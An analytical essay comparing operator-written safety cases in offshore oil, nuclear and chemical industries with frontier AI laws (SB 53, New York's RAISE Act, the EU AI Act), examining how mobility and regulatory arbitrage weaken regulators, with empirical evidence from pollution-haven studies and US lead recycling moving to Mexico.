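# Fixed industrial sites, mobile AI development and regulatory arbitrage

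## Safety plans written by the operator, from refineries to frontier AI

In a self-written safety plan, the operator of a hazardous activity states the activity's risks and how it controls them. A regulator or a law then holds the operator to the plan. Oil platforms, chemical works and nuclear power stations run under some version of this arrangement. More recently, the European Union and several American states have applied a looser version to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

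A refinery stays where it was built, but a frontier AI developer can do at least some of its work in another country. Developers also argue that strict rules at home let foreign rivals take the lead. The question is how much power a regulator loses over a company that can leave or plausibly claim that a competitor will overtake it.

### The British offshore safety case

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Until then, inspectors had enforced one rigid set of rules on every installation in the sector, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). A public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first, which was that regulation should require the operator to submit a safety case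 for each of its installations.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case, in substance, as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting in which it will run. It adds that the reader should presume the system unsafe until the argument persuades them. A safety case differs from a checklist of required equipment, which a company can complete without asking whether an offshore platform as a whole would survive a gas leak.

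Britain introduced its first offshore safety case rules in 1992. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) replaced them for most offshore operations. The newer rules require the operator of a production platform, or the owner of a non-production installation such as a drilling rig, to write the safety case. The company must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the likelihood and consequences of each, and chosen suitable measures to control them. It must also show that its management system can keep those measures working. An independent verifier examines the equipment that safety depends on, and the company must consider the verifier's reservations before submitting the case.

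A production operator submits its safety case at least six months before starting up. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, assesses the case jointly with the responsible government department. HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) gives the timetable. In the first fifteen days, an assessment manager reads the submission and returns it if it has little prospect of acceptance. Specialists assess the topics the manager assigns them and send the company a formal issue to answer wherever they find a gap. The manager combines their findings into a recommendation, and a separate decision maker accepts or refuses the case by day 90 for a drilling rig or day 180 for a production platform.

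If the authority refuses a safety case, the installation is not allowed to operate. Under the 2015 Regulations, the authority can also order revisions to a case it has already accepted, giving its reasons and at least 28 days. If the revisions don't satisfy it, it can suspend the case, which shuts the installation down. The company can appeal to the Secretary of State, but the authority's decision stands during the appeal. The company must also review the whole case at least every five years. Failing to follow the procedures it wrote is a criminal offence, with narrow defences, and offences under the Regulations carry up to two years in prison.

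HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes how this worked in the early years. Companies submitted 216 cases for existing installations, all by the deadline. By the end of March 1995, HSE had accepted 89, and no company had asked for a formal review of a refusal. Most of the work was negotiation. HSE had sent 588 notes on problems that would or might block acceptance, and companies had resolved 545 of them. In a small sample of cases, only about a tenth of the notes led to tangible changes in equipment or management, while the rest led to clarification or extra paperwork. HSE responded that companies fixed problems beforehand because they knew specialists would read the case. That is plausible, though HSE conceded that the effect was hard to quantify.

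Compliance was still a burden. Individual changes that followed from HSE's questions cost from about £10,000 to about £8 million, and HSE put the industry's total compliance costs to the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. In one of HSE's examples, the owner of a semi-submersible drilling rig withdrew its safety case and stopped marketing the rig in the UK after HSE found that the case did not show the risks to be tolerable and that the owner had made no commitment to upgrade. An owner can seek work for such a rig in another country's waters, an option not open to the operator of a fixed platform over a British oilfield.

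None of this proves that safety cases prevent accidents. HSE was evaluating its own regime, two years after it began. It had also commissioned Aberdeen University researchers to survey 21 companies. Nine said the regulations had directly shaped how they managed safety, and most of the others credited the Cullen report. Buhl and colleagues say there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. But the question of leverage requires only the narrower finding that an authority with the power to refuse got companies to spend a lot of money and rarely had to use that power.

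### Other industries, and the tie to a place

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. The Nuclear Installations Act of the same year requires a company to hold a licence for the specific site where it runs a reactor. The company cannot transfer the licence, and its conditions require the company to produce and maintain safety cases.

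The EU's Seveso rules, named after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976, cover sites that hold dangerous substances above set quantities. Operators of the larger sites must write a safety report and send it to the national authority, which must forbid operation if the operator's precautions are seriously deficient. The duty applies to each "establishment", meaning the whole location under the operator's control.

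American process-safety rules are looser. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires employers to analyse the hazards of any process that holds more than a threshold amount of certain chemicals, and to revisit the analysis every five years. The Environmental Protection Agency requires a risk management plan from each "stationary source". A plant doesn't need either agency to approve its plan before it starts running, but both agencies inspect plants and penalise violations afterwards.

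Britain's offshore safety case rules apply to a specific geographic area, which HSE's guidance, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)(Safety Case etc) Regulations 2015* (2015), defines as the territorial sea next to Great Britain and the designated areas of the UK continental shelf. The rules define a fixed installation as one that "cannot be moved from place to place without major dismantling or modification". The operator may not dismantle a fixed installation until the authority has accepted a revised safety case for the dismantling.

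So these regimes share a largely implicit assumption that the operator has to deal with the authority because its plant is in that authority's jurisdiction. HSE can hold out for an £8 million modification because the company's alternative is an idle platform. Most of what the company paid for that platform is a sunk cost, which it cannot recover by moving or closing. A few duties in the British rules also apply abroad. For example, a UK-registered company must, on request, report on major accidents in its operations outside the EU. But the power to refuse a safety case applies only in British waters.

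### What the law asks of frontier developers

The AI counterpart is the safety framework, a frontier developer's own published plan for identifying and limiting severe risks from its models. Buhl and colleagues explain that a framework is a policy for the whole organisation, while a safety case is an argument that one particular system is safe enough. Some developers have also included safety cases in their frameworks, but Feakins and colleagues object that these mostly justify releasing a finished model, whereas industrial safety cases start at design and run to decommissioning. The offshore rules support their account of industrial practice, since they require a production operator to notify the authority of its design early enough to take the authority's comments into account.

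California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That provision makes the framework a self-written safety plan in the sense used for oil platforms, though the sanction is far milder.

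New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one, which uses California's thresholds, on 27 March 2026. The act covers catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) adds that large developers must send the state a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments every quarter, and that anyone may report a suspected incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

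New York has also set up more institutional support for its law. DIGIT, a new body in the state's Department of Financial Services, administers the act, and the registration portal is already open. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

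Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, but says the law also requires independent audits of safety compliance. By that description, the auditor looks more like the offshore verifier, who checks the company's work, than the authority that decides whether the platform may run.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Since August 2025 the Act has required providers of such models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice gives the details, and a company that doesn't sign it has to show compliance some other way. Signatories write a safety and security framework, and they normally give the European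 Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market. The Act scheduled the Commission's enforcement powers to begin in August 2026. These include the power to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to have a model restricted or withdrawn.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act don't make a developer wait for an official to accept its plan. In that respect they are closer to the American process-safety rules than to those for the North Sea. Their nearest equivalent to suspending a safety case is withdrawal from the market, which comes after release. A regulator that cannot refuse a plan has much less leverage, even before anyone threatens to move.

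A federal law could also displace the state AI laws, which is called federal preemption, but as of late November 2026 Congress had not passed one that does. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of the bill's two sponsors proposed changing that bar to floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force.

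### Leaving, and losing

A frontier developer that finds these duties too heavy might try to avoid them by relocating existing work, building its next data centre in another jurisdiction, or not launching a product where the rule applies. It engages in regulatory arbitrage when it chooses the location or legal form of its work so that a weaker rule applies, while changing little about the work itself. Its success depends partly on what brings a developer under the law. The RAISE Act, for example, covers models that developers build, deploy or operate even partly in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters.

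Displacement can happen without relocation, when a developer stays where it is and obeys every rule but loses customers or its technical lead to a company in a country that imposes none. This is the basis of the foreign-rival argument, which holds that legislators should weaken or drop a safety rule because competitors abroad will not be bound by it. Relocation and displacement call for different evidence and different remedies. A law that covers everyone who sells in New York gives a developer little reason to move its offices to Texas, but it does not apply to a foreign laboratory that never sells in New York.

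## What leaving costs, and how it sets a regulator's bargaining position

### Arbitrage, evasion and competition between governments

The law professor Victor Fleischer, in *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010), describes regulatory arbitrage as a planning technique that exploits a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment. The parties restructure the deal to reduce or avoid regulatory costs without unduly changing its underlying economics, so a hazardous activity stays about as dangerous as it was.

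Other scholars use the term more loosely. *The Concept of Regulatory Arbitrage*, a chapter in a collection on law and economics, says several disciplines apply it when companies or people structure their activities to navigate between levels of regulation with different costs and benefits. By this definition, a company that built its next refinery in Norway because British safety rules were stricter would be practising arbitrage, even if the move changed its whole business. Fleischer's narrower definition is more useful here because it distinguishes a cheap change of paperwork from an expensive change of location.

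Evasion means secretly breaking a rule, while arbitrage stays within the letter of the law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the term "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent, and is more advantageous than ordinary compliance. The condition about intent matters most. A chemical company that cuts its stock of chlorine below a legal threshold has reduced the hazard, as the legislature wanted. If it instead splits the same stock between two subsidiaries on neighbouring plots, it has changed who owns the chlorine without reducing the hazard.

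Yew and colleagues also explain why a company would prefer avoision to evasion. They cite estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, which gives companies a reason to look for a way around it. But openly breaching the Act can bring fines as high as €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the Act so far, so they rely partly on precedents from other fields. For example, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that fell outside the legal definition.

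Governments engage in regulatory competition when they adjust their rules to attract or keep companies. They can offer laxer rules, clearer rules or faster decisions. One possible result is a race to the bottom, in which each government sets a weaker standard than it would if it didn't fear losing business to the others. Arbitrage can occur without either, because two countries' rules may differ for reasons unrelated to attracting companies.

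In *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast, where their only expense was the extra sailing. He argues that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to a laxer jurisdiction, and that avoiding safety rules could then become a competitive edge. He gives no example of a developer that has done this and doesn't estimate what the move would cost.

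### Relocation, diversion, withdrawal and displacement

A company's alternatives can weaken a regulator in four ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

A company that relocates an existing activity abandons whatever it can't take along. A legislature can make moving less rewarding by applying its rules to sales in its territory. It can also regulate the departure, as Britain does by requiring an accepted safety case before an operator dismantles a fixed platform.

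A company can also divert new investment by keeping its existing plant running and building the next one elsewhere. This is harder to detect because the plant the jurisdiction lost was never built. The money sunk in the old plant gives the regulator no leverage over the new one, but the regulator can offer predictability. An investor will be subject to a jurisdiction's rules for decades, and may prefer a strict regime that explains its decisions over a lax one that could change after the next accident.

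Companies have also become better at building abroad. Raymond Vernon's *Where Are the Multinationals Headed?* (1993) describes how large American manufacturers historically set up their first foreign plants in familiar places, most often Canada, then Britain and Mexico. As they gained experience in a country, they began making new products there sooner. Vernon thought that by the early 1990s they were moving towards comparing sites on their merits and were much less inclined to favour the United States by default. But he expected some central functions to stay in America indefinitely, and noted that the most important research and development still happened there. A company may therefore choose foreign sites for its new factories long before it does so for its laboratories.

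A company can stop selling in a jurisdiction, or decline to launch a product there, without moving any employees, but it gives up customers. The larger the market, the more its legislators can demand before a company leaves. Legislators in a small market can copy a larger neighbour's rules so that companies only have to comply once. Withdrawal protects residents from a dangerous product that harms only its buyers, but if someone abroad could use an AI model to attack a local hospital, residents would still face much of the risk after losing access to the product.

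A regulated company can lose business to a foreign rival without deciding to leave, so making it harder to leave would not prevent this displacement. The legislature could apply the same duties to the rival's sales in the regulated market or seek an agreement with the rival's government. Relaxing the rule would help only if the cost of complying was a substantial reason the company lost business.

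### The largest burden a company will accept

A simple model shows how these alternatives affect a regulator's bargaining position. Let V be the value of a company's business if it stays, before subtracting the burden of the rule. Let c be that burden, including any business the company loses to rivals because of the rule. The company's outside option, O, is the best result it can get by refusing the regulator's terms. The company stays as long as V − c is greater than O, so it will tolerate a burden of up to V − O.

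The figures in this table are invented. They could stand for billions of dollars.

| Invented case | Value here | Value abroad | Cost of moving or rebuilding | Best outside option | Limit on the burden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refinery | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| AI developer that can still sell at home after leaving | 100 | 97 | 10 | 87 | 13 |
| AI developer that loses its home market by leaving | 100 | 60 | 10 | 50 | 50 |

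A replacement refinery abroad would be worth 4 but cost 5, so the company would lose 1 by building it. Selling the existing refinery for scrap brings in 0.2, so scrapping it is the company's best outside option. The company will therefore accept a burden of up to 2.8, or 93% of what the refinery is worth.

The developer's business is worth 100 at home before any regulatory burden, and it would be worth 97 abroad. Moving would cost 10, so leaving is worth 87, and the developer tolerates a burden of up to 13. If leaving also means losing its home customers, the business abroad is worth only 60, so leaving is worth 50 and the limit rises to 50. The regulator can then impose almost four times the burden before the developer leaves, even though the offices and computers are no harder to move.

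Suppose instead that the law covered only sales. The developer could then keep its offices, stop selling at home and avoid the moving cost of 10. If the remaining business was again worth 60, the developer would tolerate a burden of 40. A law that covers both development and sales removes this cheaper option.

In dollars, the developer that keeps its customers still tolerates a burden more than four times as large as the refinery does, because it is worth so much more. Mobility reduces the share of a company's value that a regulator can put at risk, but the cost of a safety rule is a dollar amount. If the rule costs the developer 1, that is well below its limit of 13. The decision to leave also depends on the difference in burden between jurisdictions. If the foreign country imposed a burden of 5, leaving would be worth 82 and the limit at home would rise to 18, which is one reason for governments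 to coordinate.

The regulator knows much less about the developer's limit than about the refinery's. Suppose its estimate of each business's value abroad could be up to 10% too high or too low. The refinery's limit stays at 2.8, since rebuilding abroad loses money across that whole range. The first developer's limit could be anywhere from about 3 to about 23, because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. This uncertainty makes it easier for the developer to exaggerate its willingness to leave.

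The model gives the point at which a regulatory burden would make a company leave. It does not show that a rule is worth having, since a burden well below that point may still be wasteful.

### The obsolescing bargain

A company can be mobile before it builds and immobile afterwards. Vernon's "obsolescing bargain" between multinational companies and their host countries, from *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), is based on this change. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the steps. At first, the company can choose among several countries, or has skills that the host lacks, so the host offers incentives. Once the company has built a mine or an oilfield, it cannot take those assets elsewhere, which gives the host leverage. Local firms gradually learn the business, so the host needs the foreign company less. The host may also come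 to feel that it made a poor deal, particularly if the investment is more profitable than expected and the profits go abroad. It then demands more, from higher taxes to expropriation.

Before entry, governments offer companies subsidies and tax cuts to build in their territory, competing in what Vernon called locational tournaments. After entry, the host's attitude is "What have you done for me lately?", according to a later summary by Vernon that Eden (2000) quotes in *The realist adjusts the sails*.

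In the refinery example, the host's extra power comes from the company's sunk cost. Suppose that the company paid 2.5 to build a refinery worth 3, and that its only alternative was to build nothing. A burden of more than 0.5 would have stopped the project. Once the refinery is built, the company would accept a burden of up to 2.8 before leaving. The increase of 2.3 equals the sunk cost, which is the 2.5 spent minus the 0.2 recoverable as scrap.

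A regulator that fully exploited a refinery's sunk costs would probably not get another, because other investors would expect the same treatment and build elsewhere. Regulators therefore have reason to limit their own discretion. Britain's offshore rules give investors some protection by requiring the regulator to give reasons and notice and by allowing appeals, but the regulator must still be able to tighten its demands when it learns of a new hazard.

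The historical evidence for Vernon's theory is mixed. The theory came out of natural-resource industries, where governments nationalised many foreign subsidiaries in the 1970s. Eden and colleagues report much weaker support for it in manufacturing. Stephen Kobrin's 1987 study found signs that manufacturers' bargains did not weaken over time, particularly in high technology. A study of India between 1973 and 1985 found that companies with more advanced technology and larger investments were better at holding on to their terms. Manufacturers' plants tend to be smaller and easier to move, and their knowledge is harder for local firms to copy. A manufacturer can also keep the host country dependent by continuing to make new investments.

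Kobrin measured bargaining success by the share of a subsidiary that the foreign parent owned, and a government might not fight equally hard over ownership and safety equipment. But the explanation for the manufacturers' success seems likely to apply to AI developers. A government that has a developer's data centre in its territory may still want the developer's next model and next data centre, and the developer can withhold both.

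### Exit and voice

Members or customers who are disappointed by an organisation can leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman calls exit, or stay and complain in the hope of improving it, which he calls voice. He introduced this distinction in the book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* and later applied it to states in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978).

Hirschman traces the argument about mobile property to the eighteenth century. Adam Smith observed that because land cannot move, its owner is necessarily a citizen of the country where it lies. The owner of movable capital is "properly a citizen of the world" and can take it elsewhere to escape a burdensome tax. Smith also pointed out that anyone can find out how much land a person has, while the size of a person's capital is almost always a secret. A tax collector therefore has less power to hold mobile capital and less information about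 it. A regulator who has to guess what an AI developer would be worth abroad is in a similar position.

Montesquieu thought the mobility of wealth was good for government. Merchants could use bills of exchange to send their wealth abroad without leaving a trace, so rulers could no longer seize it at will and had to govern more wisely. Hirschman accepted that capital still sometimes fled from arbitrary rulers, but argued that in his own time it often fled from governments that planned to tax the privileges of the rich or share the gains from growth more equally. The threat of capital flight made such reforms more costly and could perhaps prevent them. Similarly, a company's ability to leave protects it from useful safety rules as well as pointless ones.

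Hirschman expected the effect to vary with the country's size. In the largest and most powerful countries, owners of capital feel they have nowhere else to go, so capital flight gives them much less leverage. They put more effort into influencing public opinion and policy, and are more likely to make concessions. He called this prediction surprisingly accurate in several respects, though he admitted his simple model did not fit an important group of small countries. Applied to frontier AI, the prediction suggests that an American developer will lobby Washington far more readily than it will leave the United States. It could more easily threaten to leave California for Texas, because it would stay in the country and keep most of its customers.

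A company's ability to leave (exit) and its efforts to influence the rules (voice) also affect each other. Legislators have more reason to listen to a company that could leave, but if it can leave cheaply, it has less reason to spend years arguing over the details of a bill.

In the terms of the bargaining model, governments can respond to exit by raising the value of staying or the cost of moving. Hirschman's examples concern people. Ireland, alarmed by emigration, took the first approach in 1958 with an economic plan to develop the country and persuade people to stay. East Germany took the second when it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. The milder equivalents for companies are subsidies and controls on what they may take abroad.

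### When to believe a threat

A threat to leave is credible if the company would be better off leaving than accepting the rule. The developer with a limit of 13 can credibly threaten to leave over a burden of 15. Over a burden of 10, the threat would be a bluff, because the developer would have 90 if it stayed and only 87 if it left.

A developer can bluff successfully even if legislators think it is probably bluffing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mild rule brings the public a benefit of 4 and a strict one brings 8, but that the public loses 10 if the developer leaves. The developer would certainly stay under the mild rule. If p is the chance that it would leave under the strict rule, the strict rule's expected benefit is 8(1 − p) − 10p. This is less than the mild rule's 4 once p exceeds about 22%, so the bluff can work if legislators believe there is a one-in-four chance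 that the developer would leave.

If they pass the strict rule anyway, the bluffing developer stays, and its next threat will be less convincing. This should discourage a company from bluffing often in one place. But a company that faces similar bills in many places might accept the loss of 3 from leaving one jurisdiction if its departure would deter the others from passing rules that would cost it more. So a threat that looks irrational when one state is considered alone may still be genuine.

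Preparations to leave are better evidence of a developer's willingness to go than speeches are. If the developer has already spent 6 of the 10 that moving would cost, only 4 remains, so leaving is now worth 93 and the developer's limit falls from 13 to 7. Building part of its alternative makes its threat more credible, whether or not it ever leaves. Multinationals have long done something similar by spreading production over several countries so that no single government can use all of it as leverage.

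A legislator can also ask whether moving would free the company from the rule, and whether the company has told its investors that it might move. Rivals' behaviour is another useful sign. Studies that Vernon cites found that when one American company in a concentrated industry set up a plant in a foreign country, its competitors became more likely to follow. He attributed much of this to fear of giving the leader an advantage, though he conceded that the companies might all have been responding to the same opportunity. If he was right about the fear, one departure could make the next company's threat to leave more credible, even where complying with the rule costs little.

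### Leverage without mobility

The owner of a fixed plant can threaten to close it. In the refinery example, this threat is not credible for any burden below 2.8, because the refinery is worth 3. If demand for fuel falls and the refinery is worth only 0.6, its owner will scrap it rather than accept a burden above 0.4. A regulator therefore has the most power over a profitable plant and much less over an ageing one, which may also need the most expensive repairs. The owner can also exaggerate how close the plant is to closing, because it knows the accounts better than the regulator does.

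Closure also costs the government tax revenue, and workers and local suppliers lose their income. Suppose shutting the refinery would cost the region 2. Ministers might then press the safety authority to settle for far less than the 2.8 the owner would accept, because overestimating the owner's limit could close the refinery. An independent authority can resist that pressure better than a minister who faces an election in the refinery town.

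Contrary to Vernon's theory, these local ties can strengthen a company's bargaining position. Eden and colleagues describe a 1979 study of foreign carmakers in Mexico, where the government's position was strongest at entry because the companies wanted access to the Mexican market. The companies' bargaining power grew once they had built strong ties with local suppliers and customers, and the government also hoped for more technology transfers.

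Allies can help a company even after a government has taken its assets. Chile nationalised the copper operations of two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda, neither of which could have moved its ore. Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside Chile and obtained nearly full compensation. Anaconda had built no alliances within Chile and received no compensation at the time.

Foreign oil companies moved drilling rigs out of Canada, cancelled new investments and enlisted the American government's help to defeat the National Energy Program, according to a 1986 study that Eden and colleagues cite. The oilfields stayed in Canada, but the companies controlled the equipment and money needed to develop them.

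## How far hazardous industry has moved to weaker regimes

Companies can shift hazardous production abroad by directing new investment there, running their foreign plants closer to capacity than their domestic ones, or closing a domestic plant and importing the goods instead. They rarely dismantle a refinery or smelter and rebuild it abroad. Economists have studied shifts in production mainly by looking at pollution rules, because the US Census Bureau collected data for years on what manufacturers spent to control pollution.

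A pollution haven effect exists if stricter environmental rules shift some trade or production to places with weaker ones. The pollution haven hypothesis is the stronger claim that weak rules outweigh wages, raw materials, closeness to customers and the other reasons for choosing a site, so that polluting industry ends up in countries with weak rules. If a new environmental rule cut a country's chemical output by 3% but the country still exported far more chemicals than it imported, that would be evidence for the effect and against the hypothesis.

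### Evidence from trade

Most early studies found no clear effect of pollution rules on trade. Some even found that the dirtiest industries responded least to rising costs. Ederington, Levinson and Minier, in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), suspected that averages across all manufacturing hid the effect on industries that could move. Using data on 382 American industries from 1978 to 1992, they compared each industry's spending on pollution control, as a share of its materials costs, with its net imports, as a share of shipments from its American factories. They followed each industry over time to control for permanent differences between industries such as cement and jewellery.

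Across all industries, a 20% rise in environmental costs was associated with a rise in net imports of less than 1%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study then measured three factors that might keep an industry from relocating.

| Obstacle to moving | How they measured it | Industries where it is high | Industries where it is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of transporting the product | Freight costs on imports, adjusted for distance | Newspapers, cement | Aircraft, computing machines |
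| Cost of the plant | Value of buildings and structures relative to shipments | Cement, flat glass, pulp mills | Books, meat products |
| Benefit of being near similar firms | How far the industry's jobs cluster geographically | Carpet mills, yarn mills | Bakeries, rubber footwear |

An increase in pollution control costs equal to 1% of materials costs would roughly double the burden on an average industry. With an increase of that size, net imports as a share of shipments rose by about 0.96 percentage points in an industry with middling scores on all three measures, by only 0.2 points in the least mobile fifth of industries, and by 1.5 points in the most mobile fifth. The cost of the plant explained most of this difference, and it was the only one of the three obstacles that remained statistically significant when all three were tested together. Sunk costs play the same role in the previous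 section's bargaining model.

The industries with the highest pollution costs, including chemicals, petroleum and primary metals, also tended to be the least mobile. This explains why dirty industries had looked insensitive to regulation in the earlier studies. The difference in sensitivity between them and cleaner industries almost disappeared after controlling for mobility.

Their evidence that production moves specifically to countries with lax environmental rules is weaker. Higher environmental costs increased net imports from countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But when the authors sorted countries by an index of environmental strictness, the increase in imports from the lax group was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

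Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, identified another reason earlier researchers might have missed the effect. Statistics usually lump many industries into one sector. If foreign production becomes cheaper for any reason, the dirtiest parts of an American sector tend to leave first, because they gain most from weaker rules abroad. Imports then rise while the average pollution cost of the remaining factories falls. Someone looking only at the sector's totals could conclude that low pollution costs cause imports.

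Because trade can itself affect regulatory costs, Levinson and Taylor used cost differences derived from where in the United States polluting industries were located. From data on US trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 sectors between 1977 and 1986, they estimated that a 1% rise in pollution control costs increased net imports by 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada. A simpler method that did not account for trade's effect on costs gave 0.2% for Mexico and 0.4% for Canada.

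For the average sector, they attributed to regulation a change in net imports equal to 10% of the growth in trade over the period, so most of the growth had other causes. Canada's larger figure fits the hypothesis poorly, since Canada was a rich country with environmental standards much closer to America's than Mexico's were. It is also hard to reconcile with the work of Ederington and colleagues, who found no significant effect on trade with OECD countries as a group.

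Neither paper follows individual plants, and trade figures alone don't distinguish relocation from displacement by foreign rivals.

### Evidence from American counties and companies

Moving within the United States is easier than moving abroad, and the Clean Air Act lets researchers compare counties with stricter and looser rules. Since 1978 the federal government has classified every county each year by whether its air meets national standards. In a county that fails, a new polluting plant must install the cleanest existing technology, regardless of cost. In a county that passes, a large new plant must meet a standard that takes cost into account, and a small one may face no technology standard.

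*Effects of Air Quality Regulation on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries* (Becker and Henderson, 1997) used records of individual plants from 1963 to 1992 to study industries that emit the ingredients of smog, including makers of organic chemicals, plastics, metal containers and wood furniture. In the later years of regulation, a county that failed the ozone standard could expect 40–50% fewer new plants as a result. Companies built in cleaner and less populated counties instead.

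Existing plants mostly stayed. The rules were much less strict for them, which made older plants considerably more likely to survive. So the rules diverted new investment and also gave companies a reason to keep old equipment running. This combination is troubling for a safety regulator because old equipment may be the most dangerous.

Becker and Henderson also interviewed regulators and plant managers in Rhode Island, where talks over a major plant could mean almost weekly meetings for two years. In counties that failed the standard, new plants started out 50–100% larger than elsewhere, but plants more than ten years old showed no such difference. Becker and Henderson think companies had begun to invest all at once to avoid renegotiating at each expansion.

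In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002), Michael Greenstone used 1.75 million plant observations from the Census of Manufactures to estimate that, between 1972 and 1987, counties that failed the standards lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output in polluting industries relative to counties that passed. These figures measure differences between counties, not national losses. If a company moved one job from a failing county to a passing one, the gap between the two would widen by two jobs, even though the country had lost none.

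A company with plants in several states can respond to stricter regulation by shifting production between them, without building anything new. In *When Do Firms Shift Production Across States to Avoid Environmental Regulation?* (2002), Wayne Gray and Ronald Shadbegian looked for such shifts among paper and oil companies from 1967 to 1992. Paper companies placed a smaller share of their production in stricter states, and the companies with poor compliance records accounted for most of the shift. The results for oil were weaker. Gray and Shadbegian thought that oil companies might have less opportunity to move production between states, or that environmental rules might weigh more heavily on paper mills.

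Rema Hanna's 2010 study of American multinationals, which used company data from 1966 to 1999, found that the Clean Air Act led affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. But the heavily regulated companies did not direct this investment disproportionately to developing countries. Stricter rules at home seem to have made other countries more attractive in general, but not especially those with the laxest rules.

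### Battery recycling in Mexico

Lead recycling is one hazardous activity that did shift to a country with weaker rules. Recyclers break up used car batteries and smelt the lead for use in new ones. The process can release lead into the surrounding air, and even low exposure harms young children and fetuses. In January 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted concentration of lead in outdoor air from 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre to 0.15, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5.

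Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2021), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, studied how a new US limit on airborne lead affected both sides of the border. In the United States, they used air monitors within two miles of plants that emitted lead. Where readings had exceeded the new limit, the average concentration had been 0.549 micrograms. It fell by 0.242 micrograms more than in places that already complied, a difference equal to 44% of the earlier average. Most of the affected sites were battery recyclers.

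Some of that improvement came from recycling less in America. Of 15 American recycling plants operating in 2007, ten were still open at the end of 2014, and the country's output of recycled lead fell by 13%. Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly flat from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. A statistical test placed the change in trend between May and August 2009.

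Mexican recyclers expanded to handle the batteries. The value they added to their materials had grown by 62% between 2003 and 2008, more slowly than in comparable metal industries. Over the next five years it grew by 243%, while the comparable industries shrank slightly on average.

To measure health effects, the study compared babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with babies whose mothers lived two to four miles away. In its preferred comparison, the mothers also gave birth in the same hospital in the same year. Across all hospitals, the share of babies weighing less than 2.5 kilograms at birth rose by 2 percentage points near the plants, from 9.5%. In Ministry of Health hospitals, which mostly serve poorer women, the share rose by 4.8 points from 12.8%, and average birthweight fell by 38.5 grams. There was no significant change among mothers in private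 hospitals or other public ones.

The evidence for the shift in production is strong, because American battery exports and Mexican output changed together while the trend in similar industries did not. The health estimates are less certain. Nobody was systematically measuring lead in the air outside Mexico City, so Tanaka and colleagues couldn't confirm how much exposure had risen. The rate of low birthweight jumped in 2009 and then stayed level or declined slightly, even though battery exports kept rising for years. They suggest that growing public pressure on the recyclers may partly explain the decline.

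A modest cost set off this shift. Meeting the new limit would cost 14 American plants a combined $9.6 million a year, or an average of about $690,000 each, according to a 2011 estimate that Tanaka and colleagues cite. Used batteries and recovered lead are fairly cheap to transport, and Mexico already had recycling plants, so an American battery collector could switch to a Mexican recycler without anyone moving a smelter.

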